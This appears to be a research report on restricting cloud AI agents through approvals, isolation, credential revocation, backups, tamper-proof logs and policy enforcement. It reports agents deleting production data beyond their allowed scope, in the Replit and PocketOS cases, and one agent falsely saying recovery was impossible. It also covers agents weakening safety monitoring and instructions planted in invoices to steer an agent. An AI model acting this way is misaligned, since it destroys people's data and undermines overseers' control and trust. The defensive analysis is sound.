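The second rule matters even for an agent with a low-risk task, because the agencies explain that approval should stop it from drifting into riskier work. In one of their scenarios, a company's agent installs security updates and can write to every part of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying records that investigators would need. The agencies would have a person review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

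The guidance also recommends that several agents, as well as a person, agree to any high-stakes action. This fits less well with the low-risk rule, because it assumes that some organisations will let agents attempt such actions. The agencies probably mean the rule as a starting point, since they also advise giving agents more access and autonomy in phases. A company that followed the rule literally could use an agent to find the cost reporter's fault, but perhaps not to repair a checkout.

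Microsoft requires extra approval for high-impact actions "like delete, export, or privilege changes". This rule is easier to apply than a general test of risk because an administrator can identify most of these actions by name. But an action's name is only a rough guide to the harm it could do, since deleting an old test file would need approval while overwriting a customer database might not.

Thakker's threshold is the strictest. He would make the agent stop and ask before anything that changes shared infrastructure or data.

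| Adviser | What needs a person's approval | Correcting the reporter's settings | Deleting a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies | High-impact actions | Probably not | Yes |
| Microsoft | High-impact actions such as deletion, export and privilege changes | Probably not | Yes |
| The survey | Changes with a high blast radius | Probably not, but automatic checks apply | Yes |
| Thakker | Any change to shared infrastructure or data | Yes | Yes |

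The advisers agree about the backup, which matters most. They differ on small changes, where the case for approval depends on what else the agent could do with the same permission. Correcting one line in the settings is minor, but in this account the permission to do so also lets the agent rewrite the reporter's program, so Thakker's rule makes sense. The looser thresholds would be reasonable if a narrow tool limited the agent to that one line.

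Thakker adds that once an agent has read untrusted content, it should need someone's approval before taking a consequential action or sending data out. This would catch an instruction planted in an invoice. But the cost reporter's agent reads suppliers' files in almost every repair, so at the shop this requirement would apply nearly all the time.

### What the providers' own agents may do

AWS, Microsoft and Google each offer an agent that investigates faults in a customer's cloud, and the agents' settings show how each company applies its own advice.

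The AWS DevOps Agent has read-only access by default. According to its change log, *What's new*, the agent gained "directed actions" on 25 August 2026. These are operations that someone explicitly asks it to perform, and those that create or modify resources stay off until the customer turns them on. AWS logs every approval and action and links each to the operator who gave the approval.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature that week. The customer first registers a role for changes. An operator must approve each change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. The agent will not delete resources, alter permissions boundaries or pass a role to another service, even with the operator's approval. In Takayama's first test, the agent couldn't restore a missing firewall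 rule because AWS didn't support that action. In the second, it added a missing network route after Takayama pressed "Approve", and the application recovered.

The role can be very broad. AWS's ready-made policy for it, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows nearly everything except actions on identities, accounts and credentials. At the shop, it would cover about 33 of the 36 permissions, all but those for the access settings. Of these, the ban on deletion removes 11, and another 11 only allow reading. The remaining 11 allow changes, each subject to the engineer's approval and to AWS's list of supported actions. The policy does not fit well with AWS's advice to start an agent with no permissions and add only what it needs, although customers can write a narrower one.

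In December, AWS released its Ops Agent, which MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) describes as the next evolution of the DevOps Agent.

Microsoft's counterpart is the Azure SRE Agent, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running. The customer chooses between two levels of access. At the Reader level, the agent can observe resources but must use an authorised user's permissions for each repair. At the Privileged level, it has its own permission to make changes.

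A separate setting determines whether the agent asks first. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Run modes* says that in Review mode the agent proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and then reports it. The page recommends Review for production incidents and calls it the default mode, but it also lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle particular faults. A team that keeps that default in a production plan would get Autonomous mode where Microsoft recommends Review.

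The default for incident response plans was stricter in March, when Microsoft listed it as Review. Microsoft also described an agent-wide setting that no plan could exceed, which was Review unless the customer changed it. By June, that setting applied only to plans without their own mode.

In Review mode, the agent asks for approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. It can send an email, post a message to Teams or query an outside data source without asking, unless the customer adds a separate control. Email is an easy way to export data, and Microsoft recommends on its security blog that a person approve exports.

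The table shows what each agent could do at the shop. The Privileged rows assume that the agent's permissions cover both actions.

| Agent and setting | Correct the reporter's settings | Delete a backup |
|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent, default | Cannot | Cannot |
| AWS DevOps Agent, changes turned on | After approval, if AWS supports the action | Refuses |
| Azure SRE Agent, Reader | With an administrator's authorisation | With an administrator's authorisation |
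| Azure SRE Agent, Privileged, Review | After approval | After approval |
| Azure SRE Agent, Privileged, Autonomous | At once | At once |

Google's counterpart, Gemini Cloud Assist, mainly investigates and recommends. An alert can start a background analysis, and the agent then suggests what to do next. Google Cloud says the agent uses its own service account for background work instead of a person's credentials, but Google's overview doesn't specify that account's default permissions or who approves a change. *Gemini Cloud Assist*, a description of the agent's MCP server, says the agent can also create, update or delete resources if "Agent Actions" are enabled. That server is still in private preview.

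AWS's agent fits the published advice best because it requires approval for every change and leaves deletion to people. Azure's agent fits the advice in Review mode, except for emails and messages, but not in its default setting for incident response plans. None of the agents fits the Five Eyes' low-risk rule once a customer lets it change an important production system, even with approval.

### Habit, scarce reviewers and fast agents

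Google Cloud warns that the main risk of human approval is that overly trusting users will approve destructive actions without checking them. This risk probably grows with the number of requests. An engineer who has approved fifty harmless requests to read logs has little reason to study the next one carefully, even though it may delete a backup.

An approval request may not help an engineer much in deciding whether to approve it. In Microsoft's example, the agent reports that a service is slow because it is using too much memory, proposes restarting it, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The diagnosis and the warning both come from the agent, so an engineer who doesn't look at the memory readings is checking only whether the agent's account sounds reasonable.

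Agents can also make requests faster than people can review them, and the Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that agents can outpace human monitoring. An agent making 20 calls a second makes 1,200 in a minute, which would take an engineer 10 hours to review at 30 seconds each.

Waiting for approval can also do harm. The cost reporter can stay broken until morning, but if the checkout fails at night, the shop loses sales until somebody wakes up and approves the repair. A Microsoft post, summarised in thenote.app's *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, calls human review crucial for irreversible actions but says too many approvals make the agent less efficient. It therefore sees the main challenge as making more actions safe enough to need no approval.

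MeriTalk (2026) reports that two US officials disagreed at a conference in Washington on 21 October about how closely people should be involved in agents' work. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted agents to do the work and then report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring as safeguards. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human "has always to be in the loop".

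Rojas and Phogat may disagree less than it seems. Rojas was objecting to human approval at every step, which Phogat didn't say was necessary, so one approval for a finished plan might satisfy both. Rojas is right that a rule requiring more reviewers than an agency has will fail in practice, probably because the reviewers stop reading. But reporting an action afterward is enough only if somebody can still undo the damage. For high-impact actions, Rojas's approach would also conflict with the Five Eyes guidance, which two other US agencies helped to write.

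### Fewer approvals for people, more checks by software

The usual way to keep people from approving requests out of habit is to ask them less often. The Five Eyes agencies want operators to classify agents' actions by risk and match the safeguards to the risk level. They recommend approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. The shop could turn this into three tiers.

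| Tier | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Read the reporter's logs | None beforehand, but the cloud logs the action |
| Moderate | Correct the folder in the reporter's settings | Fixed rules and a second agent, with a report to the engineer |
| High | Delete a backup, export customer records or change the access settings | The same checks, then the engineer's approval |

The engineer would see few requests, so each one would stand out. The tiers must depend on the resource as well as the type of action, and they must limit how many moderate changes the agent can make.

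A second agent can review repairs as fast as the first proposes them, but it may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first agent proposes a harmful change in 1 of every 100 repairs, and the second misses 1 harmful change in 10. If their errors are independent, a harmful change gets through in 1 of every 1,000 repairs. But if the same sentence in an invoice misleads both agents, the rate stays close to 1 in 100. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit the mechanisms agents use to reach agreement.

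The shop could reduce this risk by giving the reviewing agent only the proposed change and the company's rules, not the invoice. Fixed rules are better still where they apply. For example, a rule that every customer database must have at least one backup would block an agent from deleting the last one, however good its reasons sounded. The reviewing agent would then judge what the rules can't cover, such as whether the change matches the fault.

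### Letting an agent earn autonomy

Under staged autonomy, an agent starts with close supervision and acts alone on more kinds of task as it proves reliable. AWS does this with Continuum, a service that finds and fixes weaknesses in code. The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security* reports that it starts in a learning mode that needs human sign-off. GeekWire's *Amazon unveils new AI agents* reports that customers can then let it act alone one category at a time.

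Microsoft advises Azure SRE Agent customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode for the patterns they consistently approve.

The test for promotion is the weak point, because an engineer who approves everything by habit produces the same unbroken record as one who checks carefully and finds no mistakes. The least careful reviewers would therefore give their agents autonomy soonest. The shop would learn more by checking whether each approved change fixed the fault and whether anyone had to reverse it. It could also occasionally submit a wrong proposal, in a test copy, to see whether the engineer rejects it. Four weeks is also too short for rare faults. If the billing folder moves once a year, the engineer will probably see no examples in that time.

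The Five Eyes agencies also recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope and when to withdraw access after failures. A new model or tool seems a good reason to return to Review mode too, because the earlier record is of a different agent.

### Who decides what needs approval

The Five Eyes agencies leave this decision to the system's designers or operators and tell them not to delegate it to the agent. They don't give a reason alongside the rule, but their account of how agents misbehave suggests several. An agent may meet its goal in a way nobody wanted, as when one told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. It may misrepresent its actions to avoid a constraint. An attacker could also plant instructions in an invoice telling the agent that deleting a backup is routine and needs no approval. In each case, approval is meant to catch a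 failure that has already occurred in the agent's judgement.

For the same reason, an agent's confidence shouldn't exempt it from approval, since an agent that believes the invoice may be entirely confident. Its doubts are still useful, and the agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is safe because it can only add to the approvals the rules already require.

By this standard, the Azure SRE Agent leaves too much to the model. Microsoft says that emails, Teams messages and outside queries proceed according to the agent's reasoning and the customer's written instructions. Customers can take back control with hooks, which are checks that run before or after a tool call, or with tool access rules.

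At the shop, whoever is responsible for the customer data should decide in advance, with the security staff, which actions need approval. The engineer on duty is not the best person to set these tiers, because someone trying to end an outage at night has a strong reason to remove an approval step. According to the senior AWS employee, engineers let Kiro resolve the Cost Explorer fault without intervention. The engineer on duty could still approve or refuse a particular change, or require approval for more changes, but could not lower the tier.

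## Isolation, shutdown and recovery

An engineer can approve a harmful change, and a permission that looked reasonable can turn out to be dangerous. Once an agent has misused a permission it legitimately held, the company has to keep the damage from spreading, stop the agent and undo what it did. Isolation limits the spread only if the company set it up beforehand. A shutdown helps only after a person or program notices the problem, and recovery depends on which copies survived.

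### Separate accounts and network perimeters

The online shop keeps everything in one production account, so an agent with the engineer's role can delete the customer databases along with their backups. The shop could move the backups to another account (or project on Google Cloud, or subscription on Azure) where the agent has no role. The agent could still delete the databases, but the shop could restore them. Alternatively, the shop could give the cost reporter, its logs and the billing folder their own account. An agent with every permission in that account could destroy the cost reporter but could not reach customer records.

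Either boundary fails if one credential works on both sides. An engineer who can sign in to both accounts may keep credentials for both on the laptop where the agent runs.

Network perimeters control where an agent can send the data it reads, which separate accounts do not. They check where a request comes from or where the data is going. Google Cloud's version, VPC Service Controls, draws a boundary around a group of projects. *Google adds agent controls to VPC Service Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an agent instructed to copy a dataset to an unauthorised project. The traffic looks like ordinary encrypted traffic to a firewall and the account is authorised in IAM, but the perimeter blocks the copy because the destination is outside it. Since June 2026, administrators have also been able to name a single agent in perimeter rules, so they can cut off one compromised agent at the perimeter.

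AWS customers build a "data perimeter" by combining service and resource control policies with policies that limit what passes through private network connections. Azure's closest equivalent is the network security perimeter, which groups services such as storage accounts and databases and by default blocks public traffic between them and anything outside the group. It governs access to data, so it doesn't stop an agent from deleting a storage account if the agent's Azure role allows it. Azure's private endpoints give a service an address inside the customer's own network, which keeps outsiders away but doesn't restrict an agent already on that network.

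Google Cloud also recommends running coding agents only on Cloud Workstations, its cloud-hosted development machines, without internet access or root privileges (full control of the machine). An agent there can't post customer records to a website. It might still copy them to an attacker's Google Cloud project through Google's own services, so Google recommends a perimeter around the workstations too. If agents run on a corporate network, the company's proxy can add a header that limits requests to approved Google Cloud organisations, though this restricts staff as well.

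The table assumes that the agent works inside the perimeter with the engineer's role and obeys instructions planted in an invoice.

| Measure | Delete the databases | Delete the backups | Copy records to an attacker's cloud storage | Post records to a website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups in a separate account | Possible | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Cost reporter and agent in a separate account | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
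| Network perimeter around production | Possible | Possible | Blocked | Possible |
| Workstation without internet access | Possible | Possible | Possible | Blocked |

Perimeters do little to prevent deletion, because an agent with valid access can make risky changes inside them. The security company Wiz argues that perimeters don't help much for this reason, but it undervalues their protection against leaks, which are harder to fix than deletions.

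### Why a disabled agent may keep working

If the engineer sees the agent deleting files and disables its identity, the agent normally can't get new credentials, but it may still have a session or token that the cloud issued earlier.

AWS checks permissions every time the agent uses its temporary credentials, so a new denial also applies to existing sessions. The denial may take a few minutes to take effect, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Engineers should add an explicit denial rather than only remove the role's permissions, because a policy on a resource may still grant access.

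AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a "Revoke active sessions" button, which attaches a policy denying everything to any session that began before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. Later sessions are unaffected, so the engineer must also stop the agent's program from assuming the role, or the agent could be back at work half a minute later. The button also cuts off everyone else using the role, possibly including the engineer. A company that labels each session with a "source identity" can instead deny only the agent's sessions, and the label stays in place if the agent moves to another role.

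Nobody can revoke a Google Cloud service account's access token, but Google rejects the token while the account is disabled. Google Cloud's *Method*, an API reference page, warns that existing tokens work again once someone re-enables the account. Google Cloud's advice on compromised credentials therefore tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes before re-enabling it, or longer if they have extended their tokens' lifetime. Disabling the account also stops every other program that uses it. A deny policy can instead block just the sensitive permissions, which leaves the account in place for investigators.

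The gap may be longest on Azure. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities* explains that a disabled agent identity can't receive tokens, but access can last until an existing token expires. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) gives that time as 60 or 90 minutes. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation can end access sooner by telling a service that an account is disabled. For software identities, however, it covered only requests to Microsoft Graph and excluded managed identities as of April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. An agent with a token for Azure Storage could presumably continue for up to 90 minutes, long enough to make 108,000 calls at 20 a second. Removing the agent's Azure roles should stop it sooner, because Azure checks them on each request.

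Ending the agent's access also doesn't cancel jobs it started or remove code it added to the cost reporter. Google tells investigators to look for keys and user accounts created during the incident, since an attacker could use them to return.

### Rehearsed, simultaneous and automatic shutdown

Microsoft recommends a fast shutdown mechanism that invalidates credentials and tokens. It advises teams to practise disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials and reversing common failures, such as unintended writes. At the shop, a rehearsal could reveal that a token still worked an hour after shutdown, or that disabling the agent also stopped the website because both used the same account. Microsoft warns that secrets shared between agents make revocation slow and incomplete.

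The SANS and AWS authors want containment to start on four layers at once, as Help Net Security reports:

- **Identity:** revoke credentials and suspend sessions.
- **Network:** block outgoing traffic.
- **Tools:** disable the agent's tools and freeze its state.
- **Data:** restrict access and record more in the logs.

Taking all four measures at once makes sense because none is immediate or complete on its own. If AWS takes two minutes to apply a denial, a network block can stop the agent from sending out customer records in the meantime. The paper also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm.

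ASD's ACSC and the other Five Eyes agencies want unexpected behaviour to trigger automatic restrictions on an agent's permissions. These restrictions don't have to shut the agent down. If the shop's repair agent tried to open a customer database, for example, a monitoring program could remove its permission to change the reporter but let it keep reading the logs. Similarly, Microsoft Entra offers a template that blocks sign-ins from high-risk agent identities, though this doesn't necessarily end access an agent already has.

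These approaches work together, but automatic shutdown can cause harm. An incident response document hosted by NIST warns that killing an agent can corrupt the state of systems that depend on it, and that containment can do more damage than the attacker. For instance, an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave orders split between two systems. The document recommends deciding in advance how each containment option would harm the business and who may accept that harm. AWS likewise separates behaviour that software should contain immediately from behaviour that needs a person's judgement.

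The SANS and AWS guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning detection rules. The agent is already running by then, so in the meantime the shop could use a few fixed limits, such as suspending any agent that deletes a database.

Even a good circuit breaker may be too slow to stop a deletion. The shop's agent could delete every database and backup in 0.4 seconds, so a breaker that took one second to act would save none of them. That breaker would be more useful against an agent that needed 13 minutes to copy the customer records because of a rate limit.

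### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where users build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app when the agent deleted the production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The agent could do this because it had direct access to live data during development work. Lemkin hadn't realised that the development and production versions of the app used the same database. SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes during a "code freeze". The freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it.

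The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore for a project's entire state. A usable copy had therefore survived the deletion, and the agent's false statement nearly kept Lemkin from finding it. A company needs recovery instructions from a source other than the agent that caused the damage.

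Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit's *Production databases* now describes a separate production database for each published app.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its production database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system. It hit a credential error and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production volume with one call, which Crane says took 9 seconds.

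Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. He says Railway's tokens had no scopes at all. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says the company did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process made the broadest token the easiest to choose. Both men may be partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, but a token for domains also needed a limit on what it could do.

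Crane says Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared with it. The newest backup he could use was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Abdelwahab says PocketOS eventually got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway has since changed its API so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did.

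Another customer had exposed the same difference eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a user reports deleting the wrong volume through the API and does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, so PocketOS's recovery is a poor basis for planning.

A shutdown would have come too late for PocketOS. An account boundary that the token couldn't cross would have prevented the deletion, and a recent, independent backup would have shortened the outage.

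### Backups that survive the agent

The SANS and AWS guidance recommends keeping immutable backups, which nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Google Cloud notes that most of its data storage products have recovery features, but customers are responsible for enabling and configuring them. Several of these features sound similar but protect against different failures.

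Delete locks mainly prevent accidental deletion. On Azure, no one can delete a locked resource until someone removes the lock, but an agent can still overwrite its contents. An agent that controls the access settings may also be able to remove the lock.

Versioning keeps the old copy when a program overwrites or deletes a file. If the shop's agent used its narrow role to overwrite the cost reporter's program, versioning could let the shop restore it after a brief interruption instead of losing it permanently. For this to work, the agent must not have permission to delete old versions.

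Retention locks are stronger. In the strictest mode of AWS's Object Lock, nobody, including the root user, can delete a protected version until a date set in advance. Google Cloud and Azure have comparable locks for stored files. But the shop couldn't delete a locked backup early either, even if a customer had asked it to erase records in that backup.

A delay such as Railway's protects data only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deleted an archive on Friday evening and nobody opened it until Monday, a 48-hour window would have closed. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a typed confirmation before a restore, which helps a hurried person but might not stop an agent that can enter the text itself.

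The age of a backup also matters. Suppose the shop backs up its databases at 2 a.m. and each backup replaces the previous one. If an agent deleted a database at 6 p.m., the shop would lose 16 hours of orders. If the agent instead altered prices slightly and nobody noticed before the next backup, that backup would replace the last correct copy with the wrong prices. The shop needs to keep several generations of backups to recover from mistakes that nobody notices right away.

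Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies want teams to test recovery before they need it. A full test would show the shop whether the backups open, how long the restore takes and whether the website works afterwards. Microsoft also mentions compensating actions, which offset a change that can't simply be rolled back. If an agent created thousands of support tickets, for instance, the team could close them in bulk.

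The agencies recommend versioning and rollback for the agent itself, to return it to behaviour known to be good. This is useful in addition to restoring data, because if the shop restored its databases but restarted the same agent with the same poisoned invoice, the agent might delete them again.

### Logs the agent cannot change

An agent that can edit logs can erase evidence of its own mistake or of an attack that used it. The Five Eyes agencies therefore recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission.

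At the shop, the repair role can only read the reporter's logs, but the agent could still falsify them by changing the reporter, which writes them, to record a normal night. Investigators would need AWS's own record of requests, stored in an account the agent can't reach. The program that watches for suspicious behaviour should also run in that account under a separate role, or the agent could switch it off.

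The SANS and AWS guidance recommends sending every prompt, tool call and response to immutable storage, so that investigators can reconstruct how the agent reached a decision. Microsoft says that recording only the model's responses is useless for this purpose. But a complete record may contain customer data, which nobody could delete before the retention period ended. The shop would have to limit who can read the log as carefully as it limits access to its databases.

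The agencies also advise using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. In the Replit case, a check of the platform's backups would have contradicted the agent's statement about recovery.

### Losses that recovery cannot undo

A backup can't make a leaked customer record private again. The shop can replace a leaked password to prevent further use, but it can't take back anything that someone has already read with it. It also can't unsend an email that a customer has opened, and it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

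Recovering data also can't make up for the time lost while it was missing. On Saturday, the day after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Railway later returned the data.

For such losses, the company has to rely on limits that apply before the agent acts, such as narrow read permissions, network perimeters and human approval before data leaves the network. If the shop's backups are protected, permission to read the customer databases is in one respect more dangerous than permission to delete them, because the company can restore deleted data but can't undo a leak.

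## Evidence that these limits reduce harm

If an agent's role lacks permission to delete a backup, AWS refuses the request, and this needs no experiment to confirm. Experiments are needed to measure how often agents attempt something harmful, how much harm a sensible limit still allows, and how much useful work it prevents. The guidance includes few such measurements, but researchers have begun to make them. Surveys and incident reports cover real companies, but they don't compare the same agent with and without a limit.

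### Policies that check every call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against written rules. A rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to one named person. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, email and Slack messaging, with malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads. OpenAI's gpt-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules, first from the user's request and then from what the agent learned as it worked. The researchers added only a general rule allowing non-sensitive tools that read data.

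With the rules in place, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the first benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second, ASB. The agent completed about as many of its users' tasks with the rules as without them on both benchmarks.

Progent can require approval for any update that widens the rules, but in these tests the researchers approved every such update automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every update that widened them, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of updates widened the rules, so the reviewer had few requests to consider.

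The benefit also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without rules, and the rules cut that to 0.5%. A company using a model that resists attacks well should therefore expect a smaller absolute gain than with gpt-4o.

*Sapien* (2026) tests policies without relying on the model to resist an attack. It assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, then checks whether the policy would allow any series of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. It tests two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash), each of which wrote the policies for its own tasks. It compares these policies with a simpler list of permitted tools that the same model wrote for each task.

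| Benchmark | Attacks | Blocked with no policy | Blocked by tool list | Blocked by per-call policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 for each model | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon's tasks are longer and use realistic software such as GitHub and Google Workspace. The limits did worse there largely because the researchers chose attacks that use the same tools as the task. In one, the attacker wants an agent summarising job interviews to turn a rejection into a "strong hire". The agent needs permission to write the summary, so the policy can't remove that permission. More than four-fifths of the attacks that got past the policies depended on what something meant, usually the content of a file or message, and fixed rules can't judge that.

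The policies only slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents finished 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. On a sample of Toolathlon tasks, the four models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with the policies and 45 without. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with the policies, up from 548. The researchers switched off a tool that runs any Python code the agent writes and restricted which terminal commands it could use, so their results don't cover an agent with an unrestricted shell.

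*Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise simulated a fully compromised model, this time Claude Haiku 4.5, on 609 pairs of tasks and attacks. Eighteen attacks succeeded despite the limits, four of them because the policy omitted a dangerous combination of permissions. The researchers also ran live attacks against their own system and Progent, and none succeeded. This is a useful outside check on Progent, since designers usually test their own systems. It also suggests that live attacks on AgentDojo no longer distinguish good limits from slightly better ones.

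A perfect test score needs similar caution. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) reports that its system, PAuth, allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call in tests. PAuth derives permissions from the user's request, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a request can be ambiguous, and a manipulated one may ask for too much. *MetaPermit* (2026) notes that a defence can also keep the rate of successful attacks low by stopping the agent from doing anything, so tests must also report completed tasks.

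MiniScope, another system in this research, chooses permissions instead of checking the details of each call. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), it automatically works out which permissions include others, so nobody has to write the policy by hand. Its tests measured how small the chosen permissions were, not how often attacks succeeded. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the best choice is unique. It isn't unique at the online shop, because two different repairs would fix the cost reporter.

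### Tests on operations work

These benchmarks mostly cover office tasks. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) is closer to the work of the shop's agent. Cai, Yu and colleagues ran a social network application on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, and caused five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and a wrong setting, 100 times each. A model at roughly the level of GPT-4 proposed the repairs.

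In one setup, the model's repairs ran immediately. In another, the model could choose only from five kinds of action, such as restarting a service or restoring an earlier configuration. The full system, GuardedAct, also tried each action in a simulated copy, estimated how many other services the action might harm, and sent the riskier actions to a person.

| Arrangement | Faults repaired | Healthy services damaged | Actions sent to a person |
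|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts freely | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Fixed runbook, no model | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model limited to five kinds of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| Five kinds of action, simulation and human review | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Limiting the model to a short list of actions alone accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage, and it also helped the model repair more faults. A narrow set of tools can therefore make an agent both safer and more useful, at least for familiar faults. The simulation and the human review were tested together, so the table can't show how much the reviewers contributed.

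Tightening the threshold cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but it also raised the share of actions that needed human review from 5% to 80% and lowered the repair rate from 94% to 65%. The test covers one application and five faults, and it assumes an earlier diagnosis has identified the right service. An agent that misdiagnosed the cost reporter could pass the simulation with a harmless repair to the wrong program.

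Goodman's rule about acceptable harm doesn't include an estimate of how often agents stray. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate this for vague instructions. They gave five combinations of models and coding tools 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or silencing an alert, and varied the wording of each task. No attacker was involved, and nobody had to approve the agents' actions. The agents changed the wrong thing, or more than they needed to, in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted and in 27.0–46.3% of all runs.

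The clearest cause of errors was a vague target. When the instruction named exactly one object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when it used a vague phrase such as "the old one". Moving the task to a shared or production system made almost no difference to whether the agent went ahead, which it did in 64.0% of runs there and 65.5% on a contained system. This supports the case for limits outside the model, because these agents didn't become much more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

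But the study didn't test such limits, and its models included small and older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also deliberately wrote many vague instructions, so the rates don't predict how often agents fail at real companies. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that spelling out what the agent may do causes a problem too, because the test then measures whether the agent can match its actions to the prompt, not whether it can work out the boundaries for itself.

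*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design closer to the complete advice from AWS, Microsoft and Google. The design gives each Kubernetes agent its own identity, restricts its network access, requires approval for production changes, and includes a rehearsed shutdown. The paper maps these measures onto all three clouds but reports no attack rates, delays or costs.

### What tight limits cost

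In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of restrictions but not their security benefit. They ran 12 combinations of models and coding tools on 89 terminal tasks, first with full control of the machine and then under a strict policy. The policy allowed connections only to approved sites, made most of the file system read-only, and removed administrative privileges. The operating system enforced the policy, and nobody told the agents about it.

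In every combination, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the average cost of a task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Some of the drop in success was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy forbade, but average success on the other 82 tasks also fell, from 72.5% to 65.1%.

The agents rarely gave up early. The researchers read 200 restricted runs on two tasks and attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the agent couldn't download it. This is consistent with a warning from Amazon's Eric Brandwine that an agent that is refused looks for another way to its goal. These workarounds wasted money but stayed within the policy. If a company has left a broader credential in a file, an equally persistent agent could find it and get around the limit.

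Accomplish AI, which employs the researchers, paid for the study. The study's figures come from coding tasks, not cloud repairs, so they mainly show that a company should test an agent under the restrictions it will face.

### Whether models can choose or write narrow permissions

An agent that reliably chose the least powerful tool that would do the job would need fewer outside limits. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a test of this, and found that agents often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a tool had temporarily failed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time across the test's 544 scenarios.

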